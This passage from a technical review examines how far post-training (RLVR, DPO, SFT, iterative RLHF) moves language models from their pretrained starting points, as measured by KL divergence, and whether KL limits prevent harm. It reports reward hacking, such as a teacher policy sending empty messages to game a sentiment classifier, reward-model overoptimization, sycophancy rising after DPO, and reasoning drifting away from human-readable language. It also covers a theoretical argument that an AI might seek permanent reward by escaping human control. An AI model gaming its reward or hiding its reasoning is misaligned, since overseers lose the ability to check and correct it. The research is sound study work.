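*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with their true pretrained starting points, though after only one stage of RLVR. Its main tests used Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a loose upper clipping limit, and the other with SimpleRL, a more constrained GRPO recipe. The trained models wrote solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. At each token, the researchers compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with the pretrained model's.

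The Jensen–Shannon divergence can compare a model before and after training by averaging the KL divergence from each version to an equal mixture of the two. On AIME 2024, it was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The changes were largest near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach. They shrank through the middle and grew slightly toward the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

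Even at positions where the trained and pretrained models differed substantially, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely. About 30% of the trained models' top tokens there were also the pretrained model's top token, and more than 80% of DAPO's and 90% of SimpleRL's were among its top three. The pretrained model gave a probability below 1% to only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens and almost none of SimpleRL's.

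These few changes accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Meng and colleagues let the pretrained model write solutions but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two models differed enough. Replacing about 38 tokens per response, or 4% of the total, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to the SimpleRL model's 25%. Matching DAPO's 44% required replacing about 280 tokens, or 8% of the total. Conversely, putting 29 of the pretrained model's tokens into each SimpleRL response lowered accuracy back to about 8%.

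A change confined to a few positions can still be large over a whole response. The DAPO figures imply responses of around 3,600 tokens. If 17% of those positions contributed only 0.1 nats each, the total would be 61 nats.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence also does not show how extreme a change is, because it cannot exceed 0.69 nats. If training makes a token certain, the divergence is about 0.69 whether the token's earlier probability was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The KL divergence would be 6.9 nats in the first case and 27.6 in the second. The main comparisons left out tokens that were too unlikely to be drawn under the sampling settings, although Meng and colleagues found similar sparsity when they estimated the full distributions.

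SFT on the same pretrained model changed many more positions than RLVR did and raised divergence throughout the response. A model whose post-training included SFT may therefore look quite different from one trained only with RLVR.

### Drift away from human language

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning before it can change in ways the reward does not register. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the KL from human language to the model:

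$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\right].$$

The average is over human responses, as in pretraining. Nobody can compute $P_{\mathrm{human}}$, so Sullivan and Koller use this definition for proofs, not for direct measurement.

One proof shows that RLVR on final answers sets no upper limit on language drift. A model can stop giving probability to human-like reasoning without losing reward, as long as its answers stay correct. The proof treats a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, so it establishes what the reward allows, and a model trained with an actual optimizer may drift very little. The proof also leaves out any KL penalty.

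Drift under SFT provably has a finite limit, because a model that gives too little probability to any response in the data distribution would have a higher training loss than it started with. This limit can be too large to matter in practice. If the loss starts at 500 nats per response, the probability of a response that makes up a billionth of the data can fall to $e^{-500{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ without necessarily raising the loss.

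Their third result is that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The theorem does not establish how steep a trade-off this implies between readable reasoning and performance. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. Its drift is 0.37 nats. Raising its accuracy to 99.9999% increases the drift to only 1.06 nats, and the reasoning need not change. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changed answers alone can produce the drift in the theorem, but they argue that on problems people cannot solve, a model must either reason differently or use familiar words with a different meaning.

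Their experiments suggest that drift depends on task difficulty. Models drifted more under RLVR than under SFT when the starting model could not already produce the required reasoning. Separate runs from the same model and dataset also developed different unusual language, so one trained model may not be able to read another's reasoning. These results are compatible with the small changes Meng and colleagues found, since RLVR requires less new behavior when it can select among responses the model already gives.

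### Behavior, internal representations and preference margins

The size of a change in probabilities does not determine the size of the change in behavior. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics or programming and tested 15 aspects of their behavior, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. Scores moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. The changes after SFT ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, and about half were improvements.

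In tests on two of the models, adding a KL penalty to SFT reduced the average change from 4.68 points to 3.80 with $\beta=0.1$ and 2.29 with $\beta=0.5$. The penalty also reduced some of the beneficial changes, because it depends only on distance, not on whether a change is good.

Elcock and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations, the numbers passed between layers, during SFT. The activations kept moving away from the starting model's even when some behaviors, such as sycophancy, partly returned to their earlier levels. So a model whose test scores have recovered may still differ internally from the original.

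*Olmo 3 RL-Zero* is a family of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained Olmo 3. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that over 2,400 steps, the one trained on code fell from 59% to 51% accuracy on a recall test. The accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that reads the answer from the model's activations, showed no clear trend. The information may have remained in the model even as its outputs got worse.

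DPO results often include the reward margin, which is also easy to mistake for distance. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tracked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model during DPO, with an SFT model as the reference and an extra loss to keep the preferred responses likely. The margin, scaled by $\beta=0.5$ and averaged over tokens, grew to about 7, so the log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses differed by about 14 nats per token.

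More than 96% of the margin came from making rejected responses less likely, while the preferred ones stayed close to their original probability. This change would add little to a KL penalty, since the model rarely writes the rejected responses. On separate test tasks, however, the log-probability of correct answers fell by an average of 0.15 nats per token when the model extracted details from financial filings and by 1.47 when it sorted requests into categories.

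The margin depended heavily on numerical precision. The figure of 7 came from the 4-bit version of the model used in training. With 16-bit numbers and the unquantized model, the margin was about 3. The two versions differed by up to a factor of 3.4, so even two measurements of the same trained adapter may not be comparable.

Yuan also found that strict scoring could make a model seem to have changed a lot. Partway through training, average extraction accuracy seemed to drop to 62%, but it was 99% once the scorer accepted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

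### Measurements across released checkpoints

The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints from several stages of its Tülu and Olmo pipelines, so other researchers can compare stages directly. The available KL figure comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which reports that KL stayed well below 1 throughout the 70-billion-parameter model's RLVR run, probably because of a low learning rate. That run started from the DPO model, so the figure excludes movement during SFT and DPO.

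Other studies of these checkpoints use measures that can indicate which stage changed a model most, but they do not agree on the stage:

- **Recall.** In tests of OLMo 2 7B, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that failures fell from 194 in 400 for the pretrained model to 58 after SFT. They then barely changed, at 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.
- **Range of next tokens.** *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model effectively chooses among. For OLMo 2 7B, it fell by 42.3% in SFT and 20.5% in DPO. For the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9%.
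- **Sycophancy.** *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR.

None of these measures can substitute for KL. If a model gave equal probability to each token in a set and training removed 42.3% of them, the KL would be 0.55 nats per token. But if training instead replaced every token in the set with a different one, the branching factor would stay the same and the KL would be enormous.

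*Beyond Surface Alignment* tested a public pipeline on story writing and found a branching factor of 2.35 after SFT, 2.17 after ordinary DPO and 2.19 after PPO. Iterative DPO preserved more of the model's range. This is evidence that repeated rounds need not narrow a model's outputs, but it does not show how far the model moved.

The benefit of a stage can also depend on how many attempts a test allows. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) follows Tülu 3.1 8B through its three stages. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better on competition problems than its DPO starting point when allowed 16 attempts per problem, but worse when allowed 256.

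The checkpoints needed for a full KL measurement exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints trained from the same pretrained model, including checkpoints produced by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

### Does KL predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL from the starting model could predict how much a model forgets, even when they measured it only on the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. For the same performance on the new task, SFT caused more forgetting. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across runs. They wrote the KL as an average over the starting model's outputs, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained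 model's outputs.

The fit was closer, at 96%, in a small image experiment. A three-layer network learned to classify digits and clothing, then trained only on whether digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many output distributions were equally accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully accurate distribution with the lowest KL from the starting network and used it for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. This supports their view that the distribution a model learns matters more than whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning.

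A later paper, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the link between forgetting and KL did not always hold in its experiments. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO had little effect on the balance between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. *Retaining by Doing* attributes reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to training on the current model's own outputs.

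Its tests of SFT support that explanation. Training on filtered outputs from the initial model caused severe forgetting, while training on outputs regenerated at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. The initial model's filtered outputs should give SFT a target close to that model, so the severe forgetting suggests that the trained model can end up quite different from its target.

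The four-task experiment by Hoy and colleagues also gives mixed evidence. On all four tasks, evolution strategies moved Qwen further from the original model than GRPO did. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions, scores rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

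## Does greater distance make a model worse or less safe?

Distance from the pretrained model does not alone make a model worse. Quality often falls when a model moves far from the responses its reward model was trained on, but new labels can restore much of that quality without moving the model back toward its starting point. A small distance does not make a model safe either, because some harmful changes require very little KL divergence. Limiting the total distance still caps how often a model can do things the pretrained model almost never did.

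### Why closeness might protect

One argument for staying close concerns the reward model, which learns from comparisons between responses that some earlier model wrote. Its scores are fairly accurate on similar responses, but it has to extrapolate on very different ones, and training then pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates.

Another argument is that the pretrained model imitates mostly human-written text, so a model that stays near it should rarely do things that people would almost never write. The view of fine-tuning as conditioning a predictor is one version of this argument.

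The two arguments are about different distances. How reliable the reward is depends on how far the trained model is from the responses in the comparisons, which usually came from the SFT model or a later policy. The argument about behavior is about how far the trained model is from the pretrained model or, strictly speaking, from the people that model imitates.

### How the true reward rises and falls

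Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quantified the argument about rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Like Ackermann and colleagues, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from this 6-billion-parameter model, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the smaller models' scores.

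Let $d$ be the square root of the KL from the SFT model. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses without any training, the formula was $d(a-bd)$. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Under the first formula, the whole gain has disappeared by the time KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Under the second, it disappears at four times that value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

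Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold reward mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the trained reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise were normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward would keep rising, on average half as much as the trained reward.

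The curves do not give a single safe KL for every method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward, and it also took more KL to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. They point out that a change unrelated to the reward can add KL without affecting either score, and that a small, well-aimed change can change behavior a lot.

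The same formula fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality with GPT-4's judgments and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so these results are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that the curve is exactly logarithmic.

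### How much distance a set of labels can support

More labels should let a model move further before the reward misleads it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much further in a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

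$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The two limits have separate causes. Moving the average of a Gaussian reward by $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ takes at least $K$ nats, even with perfect labels. Separately, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. Nothing distinguishes the other responses from average ones, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $n$ Gaussian draws is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average.

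The useful KL budget therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons raises it by about 4.6 nats. Beyond that budget, the theorem implies that the true reward plateaus, but it does not by itself explain why the reward would fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A line in $\log M$ fit almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the two fits were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt rather than training policies. This method cannot produce a KL above about 9 nats, so the results may not extend to long training runs.

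All these comparisons also came from one fixed model's responses. In iterative training, developers can collect new labels where the policy has moved, and the budget might then grow much faster. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the values of $d$ add up. With $k$ rounds of equal length, the gain becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

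The peak is then $k$ times as high and comes at $k^2$ times the KL, so four rounds would give four times the gain at 16 times the KL. Adding the values of $d$ means assuming that all the steps point the same way. Gao and colleagues based this on their unpenalized runs, in which KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They expected the formula to fail for large $k$ and left the assumptions for others to test.

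### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues ran such a test with small models. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the answers. A 70-million-parameter reward model learned from those labels, and the Pythia model then trained on the smaller reward model's scores for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated this for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and compared options for three parts of the process.

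| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Using everything gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model | Latest model, the mean or minimum of all models' scores, or averaged weights | Little difference with 70M reward models; with 160M models, the mean and minimum came close to using all the data |
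| Policy's starting point | SFT model, latest policy, or a point between the previous round's initial and final parameters | SFT was the most robust; the intermediate point improved steadily; the latest policy failed to recover |

Overoptimization generally decreased over the rounds as the trained reward came closer to the gold reward. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of trained and gold rewards. In every round, the two diverged again at high KL, which the average scores partly hid.

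The effect of new labels is easiest to see when every policy starts from the SFT model. When the reward model was trained on only the latest round's data, rounds one and four used the same number of instructions and the same starting point. Yet the round-four policies did much better at high KL. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward fell below zero in round one but stayed positive in round four. The policies were equally far from the SFT model in both rounds, but only the round-four reward model had learned from responses like theirs. Keeping the data from all rounds improved results further, presumably because the reward model had more examples.

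The starting point also had an effect. Wolf and colleagues compared starting from the SFT model with starting from the latest policy, using the fixed-size sample of data for both. Policies that restarted from SFT improved in every round. Policies that continued from the latest one overoptimized again in round two, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds three or four. They had already lost much of their variety, and a better reward model could not make up for that. Both designs received new labels, but the labels differed because each design's policies wrote their own responses.

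Restarting discards the previous policy's training each round, which Wolf and colleagues think limits the possible gains. They think the intermediate starting point might match restarting after more rounds or with larger reward models, but it failed to recover the most overoptimized runs.

This experiment is weak evidence about which reference model to use, because the KL penalty can hardly have restrained any of the policies. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so even 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02. The experiment does count against the prediction that gains grow in proportion to the number of rounds, since continuing from the latest policy comes closest to what Gao and colleagues assumed and gave the worst results. However, the policies were tiny by current standards, and the gold reward was itself a model.

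### Rare answers and unreliable checkers

A checking program's approval can also become less reliable as a model learns from rarer responses. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 1% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, about half of the solutions accepted by the same checker are wrong.

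Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in iterative DPO on math problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions to be false positives when the model needed two attempts, and 49% when it needed five to eight.

Raising the number of attempts per problem from two to 16 also moved Llama 3.1 8B further from the reference model, increasing the KL from 0.0031 to 0.0071. Average accuracy after training was slightly lower with 16 attempts (20.7%) than with two (21.7%), but both scores were above the 17.9% the model had before this training. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy was higher with 16 attempts (57.8%) than with two (56.7%).

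Rao and colleagues then replaced 20% of the correct answers with "0". With 16 attempts, the Llama model found a solution matching the false answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. After four rounds, the model with 16 attempts was still more accurate (19.1% compared with 12.7%). Rao and colleagues attribute the two-attempt model's lower accuracy to a lack of useful training pairs. A developer who avoids rare responses will get fewer false positives, but may also lose the examples the model most needs.

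### Bad behavior within a small KL budget

The argument about behavior depends on the pretrained model giving very low probability to anything people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a good imitator often cannot give such actions very low probability, because it has seen only a finite amount of human behavior.

The argument involves three policies: $\tau$ is the policy of the people whose behavior we trust, $\xi$ is the imitator trained on their behavior, and $\pi$ is the model after reinforcement learning. Pretraining makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\|\xi)$ small, and the penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\xi)$ small. Even together, these do not limit $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\tau)$. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times, a model identical to the imitator has a penalty of zero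 but an infinite KL divergence from the people. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which also lets distance build up over training stages. Here the problem is present before post-training begins.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator gives every computable hypothesis about how people behave a prior weight that halves with each extra bit in the program describing the hypothesis. It then updates the weights on the human behavior it observes.

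1. Take any hypothesis about people and any event that has not happened yet. Build a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
2. Until the event happens, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, so no observation so far can favor one over the other.
3. The second program needs only $\Delta$ extra bits, to describe the event, the reward, a number related to the target reward, and a search for good actions. Its weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.
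4. Once the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the probability they would have if the second hypothesis were certain.

A policy that follows those actions therefore satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\xi)\le\Delta\log 2.$$

Cohen and colleagues state a slightly looser bound. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the policy would need at most 21 nats for all its later actions together, because once the model has begun to behave this way, the imitator predicts that it will continue.

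More human data helps very little, because it rules out hypotheses about events that have already happened, and there is always a simplest event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This result implies danger only if nearly maximal reward requires bad behavior, for instance if a system can secure its reward permanently only by escaping human control. The theorem does not prove this assumption, which they argue for from earlier work.

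Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. The pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B played a student in a written conversation, and a policy based on the same model learned to play the teacher. The policy received a higher reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. They capped the policy's total KL from the pretrained model at 10 or 20 nats in a 256-token conversation, a stricter limit than the penalties in published pipelines.

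The teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to draw empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5), and short exchanges left room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages, after which the pretrained model already gave more empty messages a high probability. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher could also change the line spacing to fit in more exchanges. GPT-3.5 judged the 20-nat teacher better than the pretrained model in only 11.3% of comparisons, and the 10-nat teacher in 15.3%.

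In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as in shorter ones and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking total KL instead of KL per token. They also doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in as many as one in 22,000 human conversations, the ratio that corresponds to 10 nats. They did not check the training data, but if they are right, the policy was further from human behavior than from the pretrained model.

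The experiment shows that a model can stay within 10 nats of its pretrained starting point and still adopt a strategy that nobody wanted. In this case the teacher stayed silent, which is rude but not dangerous, and the reward was crude. The experiment also did not test whether behavior with nearly maximal reward is usually simple, which the theorem requires.

### The price of a large change in behavior

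We can calculate the least KL that a given change in behavior requires, as we did earlier for a change in accuracy. If the pretrained model shows some behavior with probability $p$ and the final model with probability $q$, the data-processing inequality gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)\ \ge\ q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Raising a behavior from one in a million to 90% therefore takes at least 12.1 nats. Over a thousand-token response, that averages 0.012 nats per token.

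Rao and colleagues use a similar bound, which grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, to argue that learning from rare solutions moves a model too far. But a logarithm grows slowly, so the minimum KL is only 6.2 nats higher for a solution found once in a billion attempts than for one found once in a million. They also present their measured KL values as support for the bound. For a solution found once in 16 attempts, the bound requires about 2.2 nats on that problem, but the measured values are averages over different problems, probably per token, so they do not test it directly.

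Distance often reflects learning that developers want, but it doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. A shift of 12.1 nats could make a model likely to produce a correct proof that the pretrained model found once in a million attempts, or equally rare instructions for a weapon. A harmful change can also be smaller than a useful one. Suppose a pretrained model complies with 99% of requests for a poison recipe. Training it to refuse 99.9% of them moves it 4.6 nats on those prompts. Suppose it also mentions a dangerous drug interaction half the time when a user asks about two medicines. Training it never to mention the interaction moves it only 0.69 nats, so a developer who looked only at KL would worry more about the refusal training.

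Staying close to the pretrained model also preserves its faults. KL can help predict side effects such as forgetting, though not in every experiment. But it combines all changes into one number, so developers have to test the model to find out which behaviors changed.

### What a limit on KL still guarantees

Defenders of KL limits can reply that the same inequality works in the other direction. If the total KL from the pretrained model is at most $K$ nats, a behavior with prior probability $p$ can reach a probability of at most

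$$q\le\frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

If a model's KL divergence from the reference model is limited, a behavior that is rare enough in the reference model cannot become common, however the model was optimized and however wrong the reward was. Cohen and colleagues agree that KL is better than some alternatives at preventing this. They prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximize the reward gain probability, even if the reference model imitates people perfectly.

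The table gives the highest probability that a limit of 10 nats allows.

| Probability under the pretrained model | Highest probability within 10 nats |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 76% |
| One in a trillion | 39% |
| $e^{-100}$ | 10% |
| $e^{-1000}$ | 1% |

This protection is useful against behavior that is harmful only when it is common. It is much weaker against an act that must never happen, since even a behavior with prior probability $e^{-1000}$ could occur in one response in a hundred. To keep a behavior with a prior probability of one in a billion below one in a million, the limit would have to be about 0.000006 nats per response, which would prevent almost all useful training. Developers also can't rely on a prior probability of exactly zero, because language models never assign one. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model to an imitator that asks for help when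 it is uncertain.

The guarantee also depends on measuring $K$ from the pretrained model. In the earlier two-stage example, the two stages' KLs summed to only 3.75 nats, but a feature's probability rose from $e^{-1000}$ to 50%. A total KL of at most 3.75 nats from the pretrained model would have kept that probability below half a percent.

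## What would keep the total distance bounded?

A pipeline can keep its total distance bounded if every stage refers back to the same fixed model. The simplest way is to use $\pi_0$ as the only reference. With rewards between 0 and $R$, no response's log-probability at the exact optimum of any stage is then more than $R/\beta$ nats above its value under $\pi_0$. But the developer loses the benefits of resets, and each stage's optimum doesn't reflect what earlier stages taught unless the new reward also covers it. The alternatives below are meant to avoid these problems, but some give up the bound.

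### A second penalty toward the pretrained model

A developer can penalize distance from both the latest checkpoint $\pi_t$ and the pretrained model. Each round then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t)-\beta_0 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

Both penalties average over the new model's responses, so they add up to

$$(\beta_0+\beta_1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi-\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_0+\beta_1}\log\pi_t-\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_0+\beta_1}\log\pi_0\right].$$

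Apart from a constant, this is a single KL penalty whose reference is a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, also called a geometric mixture. The optimum is therefore the usual tilt of that mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\beta_1/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}\;\pi_0^{\beta_0/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta_0+\beta_1}\right).$$

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this for any number of reference models.

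Let $\lambda=\beta_1/(\beta_0+\beta_1)$, and let $h_t$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ without its normalizing constant. The update becomes

$$h_{t+1}=\lambda h_t+\frac{r}{\beta_0+\beta_1}.$$

Each round shrinks the existing log-ratio by the factor $\lambda$ before adding the new reward. If training starts from $\pi_0$ and repeats one reward, then after $T$ rounds

$$h_T=(1-\lambda^T)\,\frac{r}{\beta_0},$$

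so the models converge to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta_0)$, renormalized. This is the optimum of a single stage with coefficient $\beta_0$ and reference $\pi_0$.

The three-answer example shows the difference. The table compares resets at $\beta=1$ with two penalties of 0.5 each, which give the same first round.

| Rounds | Resets only: KL from $\pi_0$ | Resets only: average reward | Both penalties: KL from $\pi_0$ | Both penalties: average reward |
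|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2.49 | 1.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 1.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Limit | 4.61 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The bound also holds when the reward changes between rounds. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no response's log-probability can rise more than $R/\beta_0$ nats above its value under the pretrained model, however many rounds there are. If the pipeline begins with an SFT stage, later rounds also shrink the log-ratio introduced by that stage.

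This shrinking also affects changes the developer wants to keep. With $\beta_0=\beta_1$, every round halves the effect of all earlier ones, so a safety stage keeps about 3% of its original effect after five later rounds on other rewards. To preserve that effect, the developer would have to include the safety reward in every later round. A larger $\beta_1$ slows the fading, but the drift then takes longer to level off. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_0=0.1$, the log-ratio takes 22 rounds to reach 90% of its limit, so a short series of rounds would look much like one with no anchor.

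The mixture favors responses that are plausible under both reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* points out that a response that is impossible under even one reference is impossible under the mixture. If both penalties used KL in the opposite direction, the mixture would average the references' probabilities, and the new model would have to cover everything that either reference produces. That would protect variety but do little to stop the new model from adding behavior that neither reference showed.

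### Nash-MD

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, derived almost the same update for a different purpose. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. Training then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, updates the policy by

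$$\log\pi_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t+\eta\tau\log\mu+\eta\,P_t+\text{constant},$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed reference model, $\eta$ is the step size, $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $P_t(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats one from the mixture of $\pi_t$ and $\mu$. This is the two-penalty update with $\beta_0=\tau$ and $\beta_1=1/\eta-\tau$, except that $P_t$ takes the place of the reward.

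Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium $\pi^*$ of the KL-regularized game, with

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

The step size in the proof falls over time, so $\beta_1$ grows with each round. At $\tau=0.1$, the bound takes about 800 rounds to fall to 1 nat. Some older methods guarantee convergence only for an average of all past policies, and storing that many language models would take far too much memory. MTPO, an algorithm for conversations with several turns, also penalizes distance from a mixture of the current and fixed models. According to Munos and colleagues, MTPO's proven convergence rate, unlike Nash-MD's, depends on the smallest nonzero probability under the reference model, which is extremely small for long texts.

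Their experiments provide little evidence about drift. The version for neural networks penalizes distance only from $\mu$, and the mixture is used only to generate the competing response. In a summarization test, the best results came from giving $\mu$ a weight of 0.125 to 0.375 in that mixture. A large language model judge preferred the version with a weight of 0.125 to one that competed only against itself in 59.2% of comparisons, and to one that competed only against $\mu$ in 83.7%. The fixed reference was an SFT model, so even a perfect bound on distance from it would not have covered the movement from $\pi_0$ to that model.

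### Restarting from the same checkpoint

A developer can also start each round from the same early checkpoint and carry over only the data. Parameter changes then do not accumulate across rounds, so the total distance is that of one run. In a four-round experiment, Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the SFT model with all the accumulated preference data was the most robust choice.

Restarting does not limit how far the run that follows can go. Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty so weak that policies could end each round hundreds of nats from the SFT model. Drift can also carry over through the data, because a new policy trained with SFT on the previous policy's responses can regain most of the earlier drift in one stage. If the accumulated comparisons are only used to train a reward model, a KL penalty on the new policy still limits its distance.

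Restarting training in each round repeats earlier work. If every round adds the same amount of data, training a new reward model on all the data collected so far takes as much computation over four rounds as training on only the new data takes over ten. Each new policy also has to relearn what the previous one had learned.

### Pulling the weights back

Interpolation is cheaper, because the developer averages the parameters of an early and a late model and continues from the result. Whether this bounds the distance between parameters depends on the choice of early model. Suppose each round moves the parameters by one unit in the same direction:

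- A model that always continues from the latest checkpoint is 10 units from the start after ten rounds.
- If each round starts halfway between the previous round's initial and final parameters, the model is 5.5 units away after ten rounds and keeps moving.
- If each round starts halfway between the original checkpoint and the latest one, the model never gets more than 2 units away.

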